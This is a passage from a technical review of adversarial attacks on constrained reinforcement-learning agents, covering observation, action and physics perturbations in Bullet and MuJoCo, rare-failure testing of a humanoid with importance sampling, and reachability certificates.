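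$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c^{\text{best}}}{V_c^{\text{speeding}} - V_c^{\text{best}}} = \frac{5-3}{183-3} = \frac{1}{90}.$$

Speeding in one episode out of 90 brings the average cost to exactly 5 and the average return to about 560.7. This mixture is permitted and earns more than 560, so the policy that earns 560 can't be the best one permitted. The same reasoning applies to any policy with a cost below the limit, so the best permitted policy must have a cost of exactly $\kappa$.

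This proof needs a larger class of policies than usual. The agent has to make a random choice at the start of an episode and remember it until the end, whereas an ordinary policy looks only at the current state. Liu and colleagues argue that the larger class is often unnecessary, because in most environments the achievable pairs of return and cost form a connected set. That guarantees a policy with a cost of exactly 5, but not that this policy has the highest return, because return could dip somewhere between the best safe policy and the speeding one.

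If the victim's average cost is already at the limit, any increase violates the limit, so an attacker can aim to raise the cost directly. A less obvious attack is to raise the victim's return above that of the best permitted policy, so that the victim follows a tempting policy.

The guarantee for this second attack holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to lift the return past that level. The proof assumes such a budget without specifying how large it must be. It also assumes that the victim is optimal, which is rarely true of trained networks. Experiments are needed to determine whether small false readings are enough in practice.

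### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks

Both attacks search the permitted set $B(s)$ for a false state $\hat s$, using a critic to judge the action it would produce:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right], \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right].$$

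The critic $Q_c$ estimates future cost and $Q_r$ future reward. As in the corrected critic-based attack, the critic receives the true state. The attacker uses the projected gradient method and so needs the policy's parameters as well as the critics. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't train critics of this kind, so Liu and colleagues trained them for the attack. They report that a search converges within 10 milliseconds.

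In their theory, each attacker accounts for its own later attacks, and they prove that a non-random attacker can always do as well as a random one. The practical search is weaker because its critics, like robust Sarsa's, estimate each action's value as if the attack stopped afterwards.

### Results on undefended agents

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in Bullet, not MuJoCo. In the Run tasks, the agent earns reward for covering distance along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the corridor and another 1 for each step above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns the most reward by moving fast along a circle whose left and right edges lie outside the permitted strip, so it cannot follow the full circle safely.

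The table gives average return, then average episode cost, for agents trained without a defence. Each figure covers five training seeds, with 50 episodes per seed. The maximum-norm budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged ant.

| Task | Steps | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 561 / 0.16 | 553 / 17 | 501 / 0.04 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
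| Drone-Run | 100 | 346 / 0 | 347 / 21 | 351 / 48 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 30 | 181 / 4.9 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14 | 265 / 42 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Both new attacks pushed every agent far over the cost limit of 5. The most striking result was on Car-Run, where the cost was about 184 in a 200-step episode. The standard deviation was below 1, so all five cars failed in nearly the same way. Each car probably passed the speed limit after about 16 steps and stayed above it.

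Without an attack, the agents' costs were all below 5, and on Car-Run and Drone-Run they were close to zero. The theory requires the average cost to be at the limit, and these agents' costs were below it. Physically, though, the agents were probably very close to unsafe states. A car has zero cost whether it is parked or driving just below the speed limit, so the cost doesn't show how small the margin is. The attack raised the car's return by only 11%, which suggests that driving about a tenth faster was enough to break the limit for most of the episode. On Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the return by less than 2% and the cost from 1.3 to 121.

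Results from other training algorithms also suggest that the margin matters. Liu and colleagues attacked seven kinds of Car-Run agent. One was trained with PPO-Lagrangian, and the other six came from three other constrained algorithms, one of them used in four settings. The two kinds with the highest undisturbed returns, 561 and 545, had costs of 184 and 168 under the maximum-cost attack. The other five had returns of 530 or less and costs between 23 and 90. Slower driving seems to leave room for error, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

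The maximum-reward attack caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack on three tasks, and about the same on two. In theory the maximum-cost attack can't do worse, because its ideal version causes the highest cost that the budget allows. On Ant-Run, the practical version fell at least 55 short of that maximum. One plausible reason is that a safe agent almost never incurs a cost, so the cost critic has few violations to learn from, whereas the reward critic gets a useful signal at every step. Liu and colleagues also attribute much of the difference between attacks to the quality of the critics. When they combined the two objectives in various proportions, no proportion was clearly best.

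### Why a large change in action often does no harm

The maximal action difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues used against ordinary agents, left the cost at or below 5 on three of the six tasks. On Car-Run, the car was safer under this attack than under random noise.

As in the earlier pendulum example, the attack selects the largest change, whatever its direction. For a car just below the speed limit, that may mean braking hard instead of accelerating gently, which lowers the reward but takes the car further from the limit. Random noise sometimes pushes the car toward the limit by chance, and the margin is so small that this is enough to exceed it.

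In Liu and colleagues' drone experiments, the attack raised the cost from 0 to 48 on Drone-Run and from 4.6 to 42 on Drone-Circle, where it did more damage than either of the new attacks. These results contradict their conclusion that the attack fails to raise cost. A drone has to balance its thrust continuously, so a large wrong command in almost any direction may throw it off course.

They also tried an adaptive version that acts only in the riskiest tenth of states, as judged by expected future cost. They describe it as stronger, but it caused more cost on three tasks and less on the other three. On Car-Circle the cost was 22 instead of 4.9, while on Drone-Run it was 1.8 instead of 48.

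Drone-Circle is also the clearest exception to the argument that these attacks work by tempting agents with higher reward. The maximum-reward attack, which is meant to raise the return, cut the drone's return from 707 to 122, and the maximum-cost attack cut it to 153. On Car-Circle the maximum-reward attack reduced the return by a third. In both tasks the agents became unsafe without following a more rewarding policy, apparently because the attacks disrupted their control. Neither attack on the drone was stealthy, since an operator monitoring its progress would have noticed.

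In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated two of the attacks on car and ball robots in Bullet, with ten seeds and 50 episodes. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the undefended agent's cost from 0 to 282, while the action-difference attack raised it to only 0.22. On Ball-Run, the action-difference attack produced the higher cost, 49 compared with 11. These results broadly agree with the earlier ones, but they need some caution. Three of the costs listed for the ball have the same means and standard deviations as costs that Liu and colleagues had published for a drone, an ant and a car. Copying errors are one possible explanation.

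### An attack built from 20 recorded episodes

The attacks described so far require access to the victim's network and its critics. Fan and colleagues asked whether recordings of safe behaviour would be enough. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of the victim working normally and a simulator of the same task that supplies the task's reward. It has no access to the victim's parameters, gradients or critics, never queries the victim while preparing the attack, and isn't told the safety rules. Yamabe and colleagues' attacker also learned from demonstrations, but it had to run the victim many times.

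The attacker first has to guess what the victim avoids, using a method called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It trains its own learner in the simulator and compares the states the learner visits with those in recordings of the victim. Because the learner pursues reward without knowing the rules, it tends to drive too fast or take forbidden short cuts. The attacker trains a small network $\hat c$ to output −1 for states from the recordings and +1 for the learner's states, so a high score marks states that the learner visits and the victim doesn't. It then trains the learner further with a penalty for high scores, collects new episodes and updates the network.

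Two more models complete the attack. The final learner, $\hat\pi$, stands in for the victim. A dynamics model, $\hat f$, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation. At every control step the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \hat c\left(\hat f\left(o_t,\, \hat\pi(o_t + \delta)\right)\right)$$

with 25 projected gradient steps and sends $o_t + \delta$ to the real victim. The structure is close to Pham and colleagues' attack, with a learned score in place of the distance to a target state and a stand-in policy in place of the victim's own. The attacker must still be able to read and alter the victim's observations in real time.

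Fan and colleagues tested five undefended agents, one on each of four Bullet tasks and one on a map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues had released the Bullet agents. Fan and colleagues ran 50 episodes at each of three perturbation budgets, with up to 300 steps per episode in Bullet and 1001 in MetaDrive. The budgets apply to raw observations, so they aren't comparable between simulators.

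| Task | Budgets | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest budget | Cost at largest budget | Budgets at which it beat random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.6 | 124.8 | All |
| Car-Run | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 256.6 | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Drone-Run | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0 | 8.7 | 256.1 | 0.20 only |
| Drone-Circle | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.2 | 54.8 | All |
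| MetaDrive | 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 | All |

The attack caused more cost than every baseline with the same access to the victim in 12 of the 15 conditions, but those baselines were only two kinds of random noise. In seven of the 12, it also beat both the maximum-cost and the maximum-reward attacks, which use the victim's critics. Three of those seven were on MetaDrive, where a speed filter adjusts the network's commands before they reach the car. The attacks that use the victim's gradients don't account for this filter, and that may have weakened them.

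The failures on Drone-Run at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 probably come from the stand-in policy. In a separate test at 0.10, Fan and colleagues kept the learned score and the dynamics model but took gradients through the real victim. This raised the cost on Drone-Run to 267, compared with 66 through the stand-in and 129 for uniform noise. On Car-Circle, the stand-in made almost no difference (101 and 97). The attacker trained its learner for only 12,000 simulator steps, and a crude imitation may work for a car but not for a drone.

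On Car-Run, the attack failed at the smallest budget. A larger margin also helped on this task. Agents trained with FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, drove more slowly and had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker used their gradients. At 0.20, their costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster PPO-Lagrangian car.

The group also tested whether the learned score contributes anything beyond pushing the victim into unfamiliar states. It first shuffled the labels of recorded and learner states and retrained the network, again taking gradients through the victim. With the shuffled labels, the average cost fell from 101 to 53 on Car-Circle and from 69 to 15 on Drone-Circle. It then replaced the score with simpler measures of how unusual a state was compared with the recordings. At a budget of 0.10, the best of these produced between two-fifths and two-thirds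 of the full attack's cost on three tasks. Pushing an agent away from its usual behavior is therefore harmful by itself, and knowing roughly which direction is forbidden increases the harm.

Success in 12 of 15 conditions may overstate how reliable the attack is, because the main comparison used only one victim per task. When Fan and colleagues attacked other independently trained agents on the Bullet tasks, attacks built from recordings of the victim beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions, while those built from recordings of a different safe agent on the same task did so in 25. On Car-Run, recordings of two victims produced no working attack, but recordings of another agent raised the victims' costs to 102 and 130 at a budget of 0.10. Keeping a controller's recordings private therefore gives little protection if recordings of similar controllers are public. The group didn't test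 whether the attack still works when the attacker's simulator differs from the victim's environment.

Return was a poor warning sign on MetaDrive, where it stayed within 4% of normal while the safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9. On Drone-Run, the return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the attack budget grew and violations increased. The undisturbed drone earned 1137, so its return was still 15% below normal under the most damaging attack.

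As mentioned earlier, early endings hide some of the damage on Drone-Circle. The cost fell from 54.8 at a budget of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10. But between budgets of 0.01 and 0.20, the share of steps with a violation rose from 9.2% to 26.4%, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Liu and colleagues don't report early endings for their drone. If their attacks also cut its episodes short, the costs of 20 and 24 on Drone-Circle understate the damage.

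### From Bullet to MuJoCo's walking bodies

MuJoCo has tasks suited to the same test. Safety Gymnasium, a collection of constrained tasks, adds speed limits to Gymnasium's MuJoCo bodies and assigns a cost of 1 to each step above the limit. *V-OCBF* (2025) lists limits of 2.34 for the walker, 2.62 for the ant, 3.21 for the half-cheetah and 0.74 for the hopper. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) includes a speed-limited humanoid. According to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), each limit is half the top speed that an ordinary PPO agent reached after ten million training steps.

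No known study applies an observation attack like Liu's or Fan's to these tasks, though one may exist. The closest test, in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits the half-cheetah's motor torques and changes gravity instead of the observations.

The argument from temptation should apply to these speed limits, because each body can run about twice as fast as its limit. Ignoring penalties, a walker earns a reward of 3.34 per step at its limit of 2.34 m/s and 5.68 at twice that speed, or 70% more. The temptation is weaker for the humanoid because much of its reward is a survival bonus of 5 per step, which doesn't depend on speed. If its limit were 1.5 m/s, running at twice that speed would increase its reward by only about 27%.

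It is less certain whether an attacker can exploit the temptation. A car speeds up if its controller presses harder on the throttle, but a walker has to coordinate six torques, so false readings that call for a longer stride may trip it before it speeds up. The Bullet ant is the best evidence that the attacks work on legged bodies, but its four legs make it much more stable than a walker or a humanoid. The half-cheetah would probably be the easiest MuJoCo body to push over its speed limit, because its episodes never end with a fall. The walker and humanoid might instead lose both control and reward, as the drone did on Drone-Circle.

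A speed-limit cost doesn't count falls, and in Safety Gymnasium a walker's fall ends the episode, so no further cost accumulates. A maximum-cost attacker would therefore do best to keep the walker upright and speeding. A maximum-reward attacker has no reason to cause a fall either, since a fallen walker earns no more reward. To make a walker fall with the maximum-cost attack, an evaluator would have to give falls a cost large enough to outweigh the violations that an early end prevents.

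## Disturbing actions, forces, body parameters and starting positions

A robot with accurate sensors can still fall if a motor carries out its command badly, someone pushes the robot, its load shifts, or it starts in an awkward posture. Experimenters can simulate each of these without falsifying the policy's observations, so the policy can try to correct for the effects as they occur.

| What the experimenter changes | What it corresponds to in a real machine | How long it lasts |
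|---|---|---|
| The command to the motors | A worn motor, a delay, or an intruder altering the signal | One time step or more |
| The external force on the body | Wind, a shove, a snagged cable | Usually a moment |
| Mass, inertia or friction | A payload, a replaced part, a wet floor | Usually the whole run |
| The starting state | The posture in which the controller takes over | Only the first instant |

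Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an intruder might alter commands through a compromised actuator or an insecure Bluetooth link. They consider changing the physics the more realistic threat because it requires no access to the robot's electronics.

### Spending a budget on the motors

The one-number model of a leaning body also shows how an action attack works. If the attacker adds $\alpha$ to the controller's push at every step, the lean follows $x_{t+1} = 0.3\,x_t + \alpha$ and settles at $\alpha/0.7$, which is past the limit of 0.2 if $\alpha$ is above 0.14. The observation attack on the same body needed a false reading of about 0.156, which the controller turned into a push of 0.9 × 0.156, or 0.14. For a linear controller like this one, the two attacks are therefore equivalent, with a fixed conversion factor of 0.9.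 A neural network converts readings into commands at a rate that varies from state to state, so there is no fixed conversion factor for a walker.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared two ways to spend a budget on the motors. Their "myopic" attack may change the command by up to $b$ at every step. Their "look-ahead" attack has a budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps and can spend it unevenly, by solving

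$$\min_{\alpha} \;\sum_{k=t}^{T} R(s_k,\; a_k+\alpha_k) \quad\text{with}\quad \big\|\left(\|\alpha_t\|,\dots,\|\alpha_{t+H}\|\right)\big\| \le B .$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the change to the command $a_k$, which is zero after the window ends. The inner norms measure the change to all the motors at one step, and the outer norm combines the steps. Setting $b = B/H$ gives both attacks the same total. Both attacks need the policy's parameters, and the look-ahead attacker also needs a copy of the simulator.

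1. Copy the current state into the second simulator and run the policy there for the rest of the window.
2. At each simulated step, use a gradient to find a change to the command that lowers an estimate of the reward.
3. Scale the sizes of these changes so that together they fit the budget. This gives each step its own allowance.
4. Shrink each step's change to its allowance, which also settles how much each motor receives.
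5. Apply the first change to the real command, subtract its size from the budget, and plan again with a window one step shorter. When the window ends, the budget is renewed.

Lee and colleagues attacked PPO agents on MuJoCo's hopper, half-cheetah and walker, with budgets of 2, 3 and 4 and windows of 5 and 10 steps. The look-ahead attack generally reduced reward more than the myopic attack on all three bodies. The half-cheetah lost reward even under the myopic attack at the smallest budget, while the hopper and the walker were unaffected in some episodes. Lee and colleagues report the distribution of reward over ten episodes, but not the number of falls.

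These disturbances could be large. Each motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and a budget of 4 over 5 steps gives the myopic attacker 0.8 per step. If the attacker applies all of that to one joint, the disturbance is 80% of the motor's full command.

Part of the look-ahead attack's advantage may come from concentrating its changes in bursts rather than from planning. Suppose all five steps in a window look equally vulnerable and the attacker combines their vulnerabilities with the Euclidean norm. At each step, it then uses the remaining budget divided by the square root of the number of steps left. A budget of 4 gives changes of 1.79, 1.11, 0.64, 0.33 and 0.14, while the myopic attack uses 0.8 at every step. Comparing the look-ahead attack with one that applies the same bursts at random times would show how much the planning contributes.

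The attack's foresight is also limited, because the simulated run uses the policy's undisturbed commands and so predicts where the robot would go without the attack. An attacker who plans this way is unlikely to find the growing swing that topples the pendulum described earlier. For PPO agents, step 2 estimates an action's reward as the probability that the policy gives to that action, assuming that likely actions are good. The attack therefore pushes the robot toward commands that the policy would rarely choose, whether or not they would make it fall.

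However, concentrating an attack in too few steps can make it less damaging. When Lee and colleagues combined the steps by adding up their sizes, which favours a few strong bursts, the attacks did less damage than with the Euclidean norm. In a simulated lunar lander, the agent had time to recover between bursts. The lander is also another case in which a greater loss of reward did not mean a worse physical failure. Under attack, one agent kept firing its engines and hovered, losing reward for a long time, while another crashed at once and so lost less.

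The attack can also help an engineer find a robot's weak joints. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged Gym task that doesn't use MuJoCo, the attack on one agent perturbed the left hip more than any other joint in most episodes. Another agent had learned to keep one knee bent and drag itself along with the other leg. The attack needed a larger budget to disturb this agent, perhaps because its gait was very stable.

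### Steering a robot to a chosen place

The victim's network contains information about the victim's goal but not the attacker's, so an attacker can't use it alone to bring about a particular outcome. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a second agent to add perturbations to the victim's commands. This adversary earns a reward for each step that brings the victim closer to the attacker's goal and a reward of 1 when the victim reaches it, but loses 1 if the victim reaches its own goal. Training the adversary doesn't require the victim's parameters, but it takes five million steps on a working copy of the victim and its environment.

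The victims were a simple point robot and a wheeled car navigating to randomly placed goals in Safety Gym, a MuJoCo-based suite. Neither can fall, but an attacker could make reaching the false goal unsafe by placing it inside a forbidden area. The table shows how many times the robot reached each goal in 1000 steps, averaged over five victims and ten episodes per victim, when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

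| Robot | What the adversary observes, besides the distance to its goal | Attacker's goal reached | Victim's own goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Commands only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Point | Commands and sensor readings | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Car | Commands only | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Car | Commands and sensor readings | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The adversary took almost complete control of the point robot. The car was harder to control, and its average of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 5.5 suggests that the attack worked well on some cars and hardly at all on others.

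Adversaries that saw both commands and readings did worse than those that saw only commands. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain what the adversary needs and that the readings act as noise during training. The training runs on the point robot support this, since four of the five adversaries that saw only commands learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of the five that saw both. With longer training, the adversaries that saw both might do as well.

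To find out why some cars resisted, the group trained 15 more victims and an adversary for each. The cars that most often sent commands at the limits of −1 or 1 were the hardest for the adversary to steer. The limits themselves may explain much of this. If the adversary can add anything from −1 to 1 and the motor cuts off whatever exceeds its range, the adversary can turn a command of 0 into any other command, but it can reduce a command of 1 no further than 0, so it can't reverse it. An engineer might not want this protection, because constantly switching between full forward and full reverse wears out the machine.

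Further training under attack reduced the adversary's success among vulnerable victims from 10.8 arrivals per episode to 6.0. The victims also reached their own goal less often when they were not under attack, 9.4 times instead of 11.5. Three of the five retrained victims also resisted newly trained adversaries, but the other two remained vulnerable.

Lee and colleagues argue that action attacks are inherently harder than observation attacks because a policy that receives true readings will correct the disturbance at the next step. But in the one-number body, the controller corrects just as much under either attack. The argument is stronger when the observation budget is large enough to hide the lean completely, because the controller then detects no lean to correct.

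### Are agents more robust to wrong commands than to wrong readings?

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, tested cart-pole agents with disturbed actions, observations or dynamics and concluded that agents tolerate disturbed actions best. They trained the agents with PPO, soft actor-critic, and two methods that train against adversaries applying forces. To disturb the dynamics, they tapped the top of the pole. These were stress tests rather than attacks, because the disturbances followed fixed patterns and were not chosen to do the most damage.

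The simulator was probably Bullet. The experiments used an open-source safety benchmark, most likely safe-control-gym, which runs on Bullet and which three of the five authors helped build.

The conclusion depends on how the sizes of the disturbances compare, and the disturbances have different units. A disturbance of size 1 means 1 newton on the cart, 1 newton at the top of the pole, or an error of 1 in each reading, where the readings are in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. With the linear cart-pole policy used earlier to explain the sign method, $x + 20\theta + 2\dot x + 4\dot\theta$, the commanded force changes by 27 newtons if every reading is too high by 1. On a graph with disturbance size on the horizontal axis, that controller would look 27 times as robust to wrong commands as to wrong readings, even though the force on the pole at the point of failure is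 the same.

The two forces aren't comparable either, although both are in newtons. For an upright, uniform pole of mass $m$ on a frictionless cart of mass $M$, mechanics gives

$$\frac{\text{angular acceleration from 1 N at the top of the pole}}{\text{angular acceleration from 1 N on the cart}} = 1 + \frac{2M}{m}.$$

With a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole, typical values for this task, a horizontal force at the tip of an upright pole gives the pole 21 times the angular acceleration that the same force on the cart does. A push on the pole will therefore look more dangerous than an equal push on the cart, whichever policy is in control.

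A fairer comparison would express each disturbance as a multiple of a physical quantity, such as the error of a real sensor or motor, or the force of a likely shove. Without such a scale, the overall ranking gives little information about policies.

Comparing patterns at a single entry point avoids most of the problem, and there Glossop and colleagues found large differences.

| Pattern | Wrong readings | Wrong commands | Taps on the pole |
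|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Little effect | Little effect | Steady decline |
| A sudden, lasting change | Sharp decline once control is lost | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 N | Large decline |
| An impulse of two time steps | Almost no effect, even at very large sizes | Sharp decline | Sharp decline |
| A repeating sawtooth | Rapid decline to near zero | Varies by algorithm, PPO best | Low robustness |

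The impulse results do not fit the overall conclusion, because two wrong readings did almost no harm while two wrong commands could topple the pole. Two wrong readings can produce at most two wrong commands, each within the policy's own range, whereas force added directly at the cart's joint can exceed that range. After the two wrong readings, the policy also sees the true state again and has a chance to recover, which a sawtooth in the readings does not allow. An attacker who controls the sensors would therefore do better to sustain a false reading, as in the one-number example, than to rely on a single large error.

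The score makes early falls hard to see. Glossop and colleagues reward each step for closeness to the target position and divide the total by the number of steps the episode lasted, so a pole that stays near its target for most of a short episode can score well even if it then falls. All 25 test episodes also began from the same state, so for disturbance patterns without random noise, they may all have been identical.

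The methods that trained against force-applying adversaries showed no clear advantage over PPO. Agents trained without white noise usually did best, even when the test was noisy, and adding noise to the readings during training reduced performance to almost nothing.

### Changing the body's mass

Xiao and colleagues looked for a small change to a robot's body that would make it fail in a particular way. They trained agents on MuJoCo's hopper and half-cheetah and allowed the attacker to change the mass and inertia of each body part by up to 10%. The attacker therefore had 20 numbers to adjust for the hopper and 32 for the half-cheetah. It did not alter the policy or its observations.

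If $\mathcal M$ stands for the physical parameters, the attacker looks for

$$\mathcal M' = \arg\min_{\mathcal M} \left\| s'_t - \mathbb E\left[s_t \mid \pi, \mathcal M, s_0\right] \right\|,$$

where $s'_t$ is the target state at a chosen time $t$, such as a hopper that has turned over. The attacker tries a change, runs the unmodified policy with it and measures how far the robot ends from the target. One version of the attack proposes changes at random. The other trains a reinforcement-learning agent to propose them, with a reward of 1 divided by the remaining distance. Neither needs access to the policy's parameters.

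Xiao and colleagues changed only mass and inertia in MuJoCo, and road friction and bumps in the driving simulator TORCS. On the MuJoCo hopper, the learned search ended 0.0017 from the target and the random search 1.89. On the half-cheetah, the distances were 5.76 and 7.91, and in TORCS they were 22.75 and 25.02. The learned search therefore clearly succeeded only on the hopper.

The near-perfect match on the hopper is less surprising because the target apparently came from a run with altered physics, based on the published pictures. At least one set of parameters was therefore known to produce it, and in a deterministic simulator, an attacker who recovers those parameters reaches a distance of zero. The result shows that a search can find a body that reproduces a known failure, but not that a 10% change can produce any failure an attacker might want. It also gives no success rate, since there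 is only one distance per body and no count of failures over many targets or agents.

A payload or a new battery could easily change a real robot's mass by 10%. Reproducing the attack would be harder, because someone would have to change each part's weight by a specific amount and also how far that weight lies from the part's centre. The result may be more useful for testing, since a robot that stays up with its nominal mass may turn over when its weight is distributed slightly differently, and 100 random variations might not reveal this.

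### Finding the starts that lead to a fall

A good agent may fall so rarely that ordinary testing misses the falls. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied this with a simulated humanoid whose only task is to stand. They used the Control Suite's MuJoCo humanoid but ended the episode, with a large penalty, if its head dropped below 0.7 m.

The tester could choose starting poses only from a pool of 60 million states, recorded while another trained agent was standing successfully. All of them were therefore natural, survivable postures. The test has no perturbation budget because it includes only situations the agent would ordinarily encounter.

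Of five trained humanoids, the median fell once in 110,000 episodes, the best once in 180,000 and the worst once in 60,000. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran the median agent for 300,000 more would have a 7% chance of seeing no falls.

To find falls faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a network $f(x)$ to predict the probability of a fall from starting pose $x$. The final agent falls too rarely for the network to learn from it alone, so they used the training records of earlier versions, which fell much more often. These records already contained starting poses and outcomes, including those from runs in which random noise was added to the actions to encourage exploration. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of noise as inputs, so it can learn from weaker agents which poses are difficult and apply that to the final one. It can still rank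 the poses correctly if it overestimates every probability tenfold, so it doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right.

The tester draws 10,000 ordinary poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, and repeats this until the agent falls.

| Method | Episodes until the first fall (median agent) | Range over five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 110,000 | 60,000–180,000 |
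| Poses that caused falls during training | 10,000 | 9,000–220,000 |
| Poses chosen with the predictor | 33 | 19–56 |

The search's median saving over random poses was a factor of 3100. The saving in computing time was smaller because training the predictor took 70 minutes. With those 70 minutes included, the search was 61 times faster than random testing, which took an expected 77 hours. Replaying the poses that had caused falls during the agents' training was much less reliable. One agent had learned to handle all of those poses but still fell from others.

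Choosing the starting pose is a weak attack. Even from the poses that looked most dangerous, the agent fell only about once in 33 attempts. But the rare falls weren't spread evenly over all starting poses, so a tester can find them without disturbing anything.

### Turning a biased search into an unbiased failure rate

Falls found this way can't be counted directly, because the tester deliberately chose bad starts. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that gives each result a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability of pose $x$, $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester chooses it, and $C_i$ equal to 1 if episode $i$ ends in a fall and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

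$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i, \qquad\text{with}\qquad q(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\; p(x).$$

If the tester chooses a pose 50 times as often as it would ordinarily occur, a fall from it counts as one fiftieth of a fall. The average is then correct for any predictor that never outputs zero, and a better predictor only makes the estimate more precise. Using the square root of $f$ gives the lowest variance when $f$ is exact and the outcome from a given pose is partly random.

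Suppose 1% of poses are awkward and lead to a fall in 1 of 100 episodes, while the rest lead to a fall in 1 of a million. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. With an exact predictor, the square roots of the predicted fall probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, so the tester draws about half of all episodes from the awkward poses. The agent then falls about once in 200 episodes instead of once in 10,000, and each fall from an awkward pose has a weight of 0.02. In 10,000 episodes, the tester sees about 50 falls with a total weight of about 1, which gives the correct rate. Ordinary testing would produce about one fall on average in the same number of episodes, with a 36% chance of none.

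For the humanoid, the tester needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. This 34-fold reduction is far smaller than the 3100-fold reduction for finding one fall, because the search needs only a single dangerous pose, while the estimate has to cover every kind of pose that causes falls.

The method fails if the predictor gives a dangerous pose too low a score, which could happen if the final agent falls in ways that the earlier versions didn't. The tester then rarely tries that pose and gives any fall from it a very large weight, so most estimates come out too low and a few far too high. Uesato and colleagues reduce the risk by using a predictor that gives higher scores to unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They could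 check the estimate for this humanoid against 20 million ordinary episodes, but nobody could run that many on a physical robot.

The rare falls also matter when choosing which agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid saved at different stages of training. After random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. With the predictor, the tester picked a version more than three times as reliable. The last version wasn't the safest, because reliability went up and down during training. A fall once in 100,000 episodes barely changes the average return, so the average would show little of this variation.

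The same estimator could cover pushes, payloads and slippery floors if the tester can specify how often each occurs. $x$ would then include these disturbances as well as the pose, and the estimator would give a failure rate under realistic disturbances, which none of the attacks on actions or mass provides.

Perturbations can also change a robot's starting surroundings. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, move or add objects before the episode begins, in ways that could happen in normal use, and make no further changes. For a household robot, this might be a chair in an unusual place. They test this in Overcooked, a cooking game, and report no MuJoCo results, explaining that benchmarks such as MuJoCo may not explicitly include interaction with surrounding objects. Gymnasium's standard walker, for example, has only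 a flat floor, so an experimenter would first have to add obstacles.

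## What can be proved about the states an agent may reach

A certificate gives an upper limit on the worst case, while attacks give only a lower limit. For example, a certificate might prove that no perturbation within the budget can tilt a pole by more than 8 degrees. If the pole counts as fallen at 12 degrees, that proof rules out a fall, which no number of failed attacks can do. If the best provable limit is 15 degrees, the result is inconclusive, because the pole may be unsafe or the proof may be too crude.

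### Following every possible state

The standard method is reachability analysis. Instead of simulating one episode, it tracks a set $X_t$ that contains every state the body could be in at step $t$, whatever the attacker does. For an observation attack, each new set must satisfy

$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(s, \pi(\hat s)) \;:\; s \in X_t,\; \hat s \in B(s) \,\},$$

where $f$ is the physics, $\pi$ the policy and $B(s)$ the set of false readings permitted in state $s$. The calculation goes as follows.

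1. Start with the set of possible starting states, often a small box.
2. Enlarge it by the perturbation budget, which gives every reading that the policy might receive.
3. Bound the actions that the policy could output for any of those readings.
4. Push the possible states and actions through the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state.
5. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe set $U$. If it doesn't, no permitted attack can cause a failure at this step, and the calculation returns to step 2 with the new set.

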